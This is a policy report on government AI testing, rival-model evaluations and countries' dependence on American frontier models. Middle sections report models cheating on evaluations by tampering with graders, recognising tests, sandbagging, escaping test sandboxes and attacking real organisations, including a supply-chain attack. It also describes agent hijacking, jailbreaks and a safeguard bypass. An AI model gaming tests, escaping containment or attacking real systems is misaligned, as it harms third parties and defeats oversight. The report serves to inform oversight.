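The EU's AI Act gives the strongest formal right of access to models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The office has had the power to fine developers only since August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that the law's effect also depends on unfinished technical standards and on whether the responsible institutions have enough capacity.

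China can keep a public AI service off the market, but its required assessments have focused heavily on whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. The China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to foreign testing institutes, is a coalition of existing research organisations with no regulatory powers. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary tools, and South Korea has a comprehensive AI law. Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to an international network of testing institutes that met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods.

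So far, AISI's reputation has helped it more than legal power could have. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, credits its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and good staff. CEPA says that hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped companies trust it. Developers also benefit because AISI finds faults in their products for free. But a developer can end the arrangement whenever testing becomes inconvenient.

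Even developers that cooperate with testing control much of what outsiders see. Scale AI complains that companies decide what gets tested, how, and what becomes public. Scale AI would profit from a larger official testing programme, but its complaint fits how the testing agreements work. Most of them concern models approaching release, which a company may already have been using internally for months. Chinese developers are unlikely to give Western governments early access, so those governments can usually test a Chinese model only after its release.

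The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 adds private inspection. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies promised to let "independent auditors" check whether their systems work as intended. This promise is also voluntary, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays has reasons not to upset it.

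### The price compared with a training programme

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country without a frontier developer could fund independent testing, and train people to run and adapt AI systems, for tens of millions of dollars a year. They estimate that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, enough to fund AISI at its current budget for roughly 35 to 60 years.

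Testing costs little because testers use models that developers have already trained. If developers withdraw access, a testing budget buys much less, because the country can study only open-weight models and products on public sale. AISI's £66 million doesn't include the full cost of the supercomputers it uses.

Testing will also become more expensive as models take on longer tasks. A baseline for a 270-hour task, with the same three experts at £100 an hour, would cost £81,000, and 50 such tasks would cost about £4 million. AISI could afford that, but each expert would spend almost seven working weeks on one task, and developers may release several new models in that time.

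### Testing behaviour and understanding mechanisms

A behavioural test shows what a model did under the conditions the testers chose. If the model completes a task, that proves it can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions. Good behaviour in a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Interpretability researchers hope to reduce this uncertainty by looking at the calculations inside the model.

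The main difficulty is that a single unit in the network usually responds to many unrelated things. A common method treats the numbers that represent a model's internal state at one moment, x, as a mixture of simpler patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern that may correspond to a concept, such as a particular bridge or an insecure piece of code, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. A second, smaller program learns the patterns by minimising

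|x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)|² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using many patterns at once, with λ setting how heavily. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern most and try to name the pattern. To check the name, they can strengthen the pattern artificially and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

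In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that his company had found more than 30 million such patterns in one mid-sized model, although even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers could also trace some chains of reasoning. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a pattern for Texas and then used that to arrive at Austin.

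Amodei wants a test, similar to a medical scan, that would show whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to particular tricks. In one exercise, an Anthropic team deliberately planted a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei expected a reliable scan to take five to ten years to develop, and he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of brilliant experts might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

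He argued that if democracies are clearly ahead as they approach very powerful AI, they can slow down and give interpretability research some of the time it still needs without losing their lead. He thought export controls might produce a lead of one or two years, which could decide whether interpretability tools work in time. He expected competition to make any pause almost impossible if China is level with them.

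Amodei's argument combines the compute-first and evaluation-first positions, because it treats a lead in chips as useful for more than running more models. It requires a bigger lead than the few months the United States has usually had. Several competing American companies also share that lead, so one that pauses may fall behind the others. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down without waiting for a lead of a year or two.

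Others doubt that interpretability can give the assurance Amodei hopes for. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that it should be one safeguard among several, since researchers cannot be sure they have found every relevant pattern. Interpretability research also requires the model's parameters or the developer's help, while behavioural tests require only the ability to query the model. A government that depends on voluntary access may therefore find interpretability research harder to do, except on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can study.

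### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests AI models, published three estimates of the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. This time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. The estimates differ because METR scored the results in different ways.

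Cheating can produce a spread in test results. A model may find the answer key or tamper with the program that grades its work. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and CAISI has published research on the same problem. Testers can count a run with cheating as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure may hide a real ability, since the model might have done the task honestly without the shortcut, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

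Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, and it succeeds honestly in four runs, fails in three and cheats in three. If p is its success rate, a simple version of the usual calculation gives

time horizon = 16 hours × 2^(ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ b)

where b measures how steeply success falls each time the tasks double in length. The numbers in the table are invented, with b set at 0.4.

| Treatment of the three runs with cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
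|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 of 7, or 57% | 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | 69 hours |

A difference of three successes in ten runs changes the answer almost ninefold. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the task length at which half the runs succeed. If success fell twice as fast, with b at 0.8, the results would range from 11 to 33 hours.

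METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours or more, at least a 24-fold difference. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals more than 18 months of progress, which is longer than the United States' lead over China has ever been on Epoch AI's measure. An official who saw only one of these estimates might think the model fairly ordinary or want to stop its release, depending on which one it was.

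### Tests that models finish or recognise

METR's higher estimates also rely on extending a curve beyond most of the data, because few of its tasks take people anywhere near 71 hours. Testers run out of hard tasks because a good one takes months to design and a model may master it soon after.

AISI's simulated attacks show how quickly models are improving. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model had completed a realistic attack on an imitation company network from start to finish. By early May, two models had completed one of AISI's simulations, and by July the strongest closed models were finishing the 32-step simulation in six or seven attempts out of ten. Once a model succeeds nearly every time, evaluators can no longer use the test to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

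Models can also work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from real systems. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

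A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic used interpretability to look for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with it in September 2025. This is one of the better practical arguments for interpretability, because the model's answers alone could not have shown how much its suspicion was affecting them.

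A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If a government bases restrictions on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer or a model could gain from a low score. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

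Hacking evaluations need realistic targets and models with reduced safeguards, so a test can become a real attack if containment fails. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

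The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. One model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. AISI published an incident report, described new security measures on 1 October and acknowledged that more work remained. Even the best-funded public tester lost control of an evaluation, so a new institute with a tenth of its budget should be cautious about running hacking evaluations.

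Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people in charge at OpenAI. They think the models followed their instructions, and that the company had switched off safeguards without properly isolating the models. They see containment as a skill that any organisation can practise, even one with no frontier model.

AISI's later work suggests that the model matters too. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Better isolation would limit the damage from such a model, but its users would still face the same tendency outside the test.

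Cutting a test off from the internet makes it harder for the model to escape, but it also makes the test less informative. The model loses tools that a real attacker would have, and it may find it easier to recognise that it is being tested. Testers can build imitation websites, software stores and email accounts, but this takes more engineers and more time. A budget that covers only running models will therefore be too small, particularly for a country that wants to test hacking ability on its own.

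## What governments learn by testing rivals' and new models

Governments test AI models to learn how good a rival's systems are and to find dangerous new abilities before many people can use the models. Britain and the United States have published results from both kinds of testing, so outsiders can check how accurate the results were and whether anyone acted on them.

### American tests of Chinese models

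The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Two months later CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

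CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A bank or ministry could use these figures when choosing a model.

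Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Foreign buyers may distrust a testing body whose minister promotes American AI, even if its measurements are sound.

The results also go out of date quickly. CAISI reported in 2025 that one American model matched DeepSeek's V3.1 at a 35 per cent lower cost. In July 2026 AISI compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved, and put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither refutes the other, but an official who remembered only the first would have the wrong idea about Chinese prices.

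CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates why a state might want its own tests. Z.ai had rated its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result.

| Benchmark (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
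|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, software, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench, hacking, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics, public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Tuning to the public test may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but PortBench may also be harder. The mathematics test no longer separates the three models.

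CAISI combines its scores with a method based on item response theory, which comes from school examinations. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models given different tests. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-rated model solves a task half the time, the higher-rated one should solve it 10 times in 11. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about level on hacking with Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

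GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than one might have expected from CAISI's 2025 results. None of the 31 published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed American models but later than other open-weight models.

### One week with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Other countries were deciding whose models to use, and on 17 July Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation to Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). On 23 July, four days before the weights were due, the British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

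The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

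The testers also ran AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

These figures are rough. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21 per cent on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 2 to 40 per cent. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. A model could do badly on 41 flaws in one piece of software but well at other kinds of attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.

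The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which is a sensible way to compare the most each model can do, as an intelligence agency would want to know. The results are less useful for judging what criminals could do, since they would face those safeguards on the American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed. The weaker Chinese model could well be more useful to a criminal.

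### How long defenders have

AISI estimated in July 2026, from two comparisons, that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, lag by four to seven months on hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step simulation, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations.

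CAISI had also found, using different tasks, that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform their best, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Some months from now, anyone may be able to use an open model to do what the best closed models can do today. The open model's developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The lag is long enough for a company that can update its software in a few weeks, but not for a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment, even if the hospital starts on the day it is warned.

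An accurate estimate of a rival's capabilities can also prevent an expensive overreaction, such as the American alarm of the late 1950s over a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. But the same estimate can support opposite policies. An opponent of export controls can take a lag of four to seven months as proof that the controls have failed, and a supporter can take it as proof that the lead is too small to risk relaxing them. A more precise estimate will not settle the argument unless officials decide beforehand what figure would change their minds.

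A bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For decisions like this, hijacking and jailbreak rates matter more than whether the models are four months behind or seven.

### The warning about Mythos

The clearest case of early warning is AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

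AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

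A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

AISI could recognise a jump in hacking ability because it had earlier results for comparison. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a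 new trend or a single jump. A government that began testing in April 2026 would not have known that the two models had exceeded a trend.

Anthropic acted first. It gave Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before such models became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep good logs. Washington followed in June with an executive order. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order, which it calls a marked departure for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow innovation.

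It is hard to tell how much AISI contributed to that change. Anthropic had itself announced the danger, so Washington might have acted without a British test. But that test may have been more credible than Anthropic's warning, because AISI had no model to sell and a company that calls its own product too dangerous to release is also advertising it.

### Review before release in the United States

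President Trump cancelled a first signing of the order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June 2026 includes the NSA's secret assessment and the voluntary review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump also told agencies to speed up AI-based cyber defence and give priority to prosecuting AI-enabled attacks. The government can do both without delaying a model.

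The order bars agencies from turning the review into a licence or a permit. It is less clear how voluntary the review is in practice, since TechTarget (2026) suggests that a company that wants federal contracts may hesitate to refuse. After the June licensing order against Anthropic, a developer that declines a review cannot assume that Washington has no other way to stop it.

Outsiders know very little about the reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the framework before the White House briefed them in August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the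 review led OpenAI to change anything.

The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to AP. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testers would still have if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside firms.

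Governments can build tests that developers have not seen. CAISI, now called CAISSI, worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models got roughly half of the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they answered it in most cases.

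### When a test is worth paying for

A test is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a health ministry hears that a new model may be able to break into hospital networks, and its officials put the chance at 20 per cent. They can either do nothing or secure the networks now, which would prevent all the damage. The costs in this example are invented.

| Choice | Model is dangerous (20%) | Model is harmless (80%) | Expected cost |
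|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the networks | £30 million | £30 million | £30 million |
| Do nothing | £200 million | £0 | £40 million |

Without a test, the ministry should secure the networks, because that costs £30 million and leaving them unsecured has an expected cost of £40 million. With a perfect test, it would spend the £30 million only if the model were dangerous. The chance of that is one in five, so the expected cost would fall to £6 million. The test is therefore worth up to £24 million.

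Now suppose the test is wrong one time in ten, whether the model is dangerous or harmless. It raises an alarm 26 per cent of the time, and the ministry pays £30 million after each alarm, an average of £7.8 million. It misses a real danger 2 per cent of the time, and each miss causes a £200 million loss, an average of £4 million. The average total cost is £11.8 million.

| Situation | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
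|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, 20% chance of danger | £30 million | £6 million | £24 million |
| Test wrong one time in ten, 20% chance | £30 million | £11.8 million | £18.2 million |
| Test wrong one time in ten, 90% chance | £30 million | £30 million | £0 |
| Perfect test, 20% chance, but the ministry cannot make hospitals act | £40 million | £40 million | £0 |

In the third row, officials are already nearly sure of the danger. Even if the test finds nothing, the chance of danger is still 50 per cent and the expected loss is £100 million, so they secure the networks anyway. In the last row, the test is perfect but has no value because the ministry cannot act on the result.

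Secrecy also lowers the value of a test, because fewer people can act on the result. A hospital cannot respond to a finding that only officials with security clearances may read. Publishing a score or refusal rate gives attackers little help. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models. He cited the safeguards finding as an example of what the published tests had revealed, and wrote that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment that month (Khanna 2026).

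### Knowledge without power

Critics of the evaluation-first position say that knowing about a model changes little for a state without chips, models or authority. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat unused for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. This happened even though the United States had more chips and better models than any other country.

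AISI describes the preparation time as a window for defenders who have the most capable closed models, and American companies choose who gets access to those models. Britain could measure what Mythos did to a simulated network, but Anthropic decided which organisations could use it to find their own weaknesses. A country with no organisations in that group is warned of the threat but lacks the best tool for responding to it.

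Many useful responses, however, need no frontier model. Any hospital can follow AISI's advice on updates, access and logging, and any ministry can refuse to buy an agent that is easy to hijack. A test of a rival's model can also be quick and easy to share. The same former official notes that the United States and nine other governments already exchange testing methods, and says the Kimi K3 assessment proves that allies can publish results within days.

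That reply works well against the points about chips and models, since the cheapest defences require neither. It is weaker on authority, because somebody must be able to order the updates, refuse the purchase or delay the release. The R1 case suggests that even a government with those powers needs to decide in advance who will use them.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would tie the release of AI models to test results. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, and the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for dangerous hacking, chemical, biological and radiological abilities. A developer could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill had gone to committee by mid-November.

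## What countries without a frontier developer can choose

Most countries use frontier models that run in American companies' data centres, and in June 2026 Washington showed how quickly it can cut off that access. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an order requiring licences for foreign users, and Anthropic switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans.

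### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The department acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if its findings are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

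Washington had some reason to worry about foreign users. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers used ordinary commercial accounts, so a rule based on nationality might not have stopped them.

The legal basis for the order was new. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about items that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had told companies that giving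 foreigners remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In practice this let a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

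The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its compute. Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with Washington. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes allies in the same position when they met in Ankara in July.

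The immediate damage was probably modest. Both models had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them heavily, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, including customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms. Governments worry more that Washington could send the same kind of letter about a model they have used for years. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

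Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington did not seriously consider how the cut-off would affect allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as collateral damage from a domestic decision about cybersecurity. On that view, allies could not have prevented it by being more cooperative. Middle powers, meaning countries with real economic weight but no frontier developer, can respond by building their own model, making their access to foreign models harder to cut off, or using their markets to influence what foreign developers build.

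### The price of a frontier model

Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his numbers could be far off and claims only that the order of magnitude is right.

| Item | Leicht's estimate, in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industry on side, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
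| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Compute takes up well over half of the money. Leicht assumes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly half as many AI chips as Nvidia was due to make in 2026. He reasons that a new developer serves few customers at first, so it needs less compute for inference than an American company but at least as much for experiments.

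Some of the smaller figures look too high. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his own rate of $5 million to $8 million a year each, they would cost $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. The difference hardly changes the total.

No middle power could pay for this alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition that starts with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because they rely on American security guarantees. Members would contribute most of the money and infrastructure in advance, so that Washington could not easily persuade one to leave. Researchers would run the project like a private AI company, and ministers from each country would handle the politics. Governments would own most of the shares and could later sell some, as they did with Airbus.

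The project would depend on American goodwill for at least two years, the time Leicht thinks it would need to release a frontier model:

- It would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could use export controls to stop the sales. Leicht would threaten to withhold European chipmaking machines if Washington tried, and he hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the coalition to protect its own supplies.
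- It would have to recruit people from American laboratories, partly because they know methods that nobody has published. This gets harder as those laboratories restrict what each employee can see.
- It would need American AI agents to write much of its code. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models.

Leicht predicts that no cabinet will risk $500 billion on what it still considers a speculative technology. He offers the plan to enthusiasts as a blueprint and to sceptics as proof that the idea is impractical.

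### What national programmes have bought

Governments have already spent large sums on less ambitious programmes. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results using research by the Carnegie Endowment and CNAS, among others:

| Country or bloc | Main investment | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, including the Falcon open-weight models and a planned 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions, and limits on cooperation with China |
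| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned, with a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American rules on technology |
| European Union | A target of €200 billion, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
| India | Models trained on Indian languages and used in health and education | Foreign money and chips |
| Kenya | A data centre campus powered by geothermal energy | Foreign platforms and hardware |

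The Emirati figure is almost a third of Leicht's price, but it covers AI investments at home and abroad, and only part of it went into building models. The investments have not produced a developer that competes at the frontier. To get American technology, the UAE also accepted restrictions that most European governments would struggle to justify to voters.

The EU's headline figure of €200 billion is misleading in a different way, because €150 billion of it is a pledge by industry. Even if all five sites open, they will hold about 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of what Leicht thinks a single frontier project needs.

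About 70 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. CNAS concludes that countries that build national data centres to avoid depending on American cloud companies mostly end up depending on another part of the American supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China with a credible path to an independent frontier model. They point out that both countries also depend on foreign chipmaking, so complete independence may be the wrong standard. Most other countries adapt open-weight models to local languages and tasks, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs single-digit millions of dollars per model.

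### A weaker national model as a fallback

A country could also build a model that it knows will trail the frontier and keep it for emergencies. *Against Comparative Advantage* sets out the strongest case for such projects, although its author previously worked on a British government taskforce that rejected a national "BritGPT" as a poor use of public money. The essay compares these projects to South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to make machinery instead of steel because it lacked iron ore, skills and nearby customers. By 1981 the bank called the Korean company POSCO the most efficient steelmaker in the world.

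That comparison has limits, since a steel mill stays useful for decades and a model may be outdated within a year. The stronger argument is that the alternatives may become harder to get. American companies increasingly reserve their best models for approved customers, and open-weight developers may stop publishing, as Alibaba did with its latest two Qwen models. A state-backed laboratory could keep improving the best open models, and domestic firms and security agencies could build on them with private data. If the resulting models were good enough, American companies would also have less power to raise prices or impose conditions.

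Leicht argues against deliberately building models that trail the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models and those models decide wars and markets, he argues, second-best models would be of little help. If the United States keeps selling its best models, a country does better to buy them and spend the savings on using them well.

His argument skips the cases in between. In June, Washington withdrew two models for less than three weeks, and a country with a decent substitute would have lost little. The bigger problem with a national fallback is that a government can download a strong open-weight model for free. A national model is worth building only if it is more trustworthy than the best free one or better at something the country needs. Trust is probably the better reason for most countries, because a government knows exactly what data went into a model it trained itself.

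### Asking for guaranteed access

The cheapest protection against losing access to American AI would be a promise from Washington. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models when he went to Washington to bring the EU into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he did not get even an informal assurance. G7 leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners".

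Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. In his view, officials panicked over a possible security flaw and used export controls because they had no other tool. Washington could pressure its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. He still recommends that Washington guarantee access, because the fear itself pushes Europeans towards other suppliers.

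Reiners makes a good case against the idea of a deliberate "kill switch", but allies lost access in June even though nobody was trying to coerce them. An agreement could reduce that risk by setting out in advance how to handle emergencies. Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't tell users apart, and the department took two weeks to decide whom to exempt. If allied governments and infrastructure operators were already on a verified list, a developer could obey a similar order without cutting them off.

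Access also comes with conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to ask for limits on Chinese technology, security commitments or purchases of American products in return, as it did with the Emirates. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that the US Treasury Secretary used a visit to Japan to announce which Japanese banks would get Mythos. In November 2026 Washington sought to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared losing the freedom to make their own rules.

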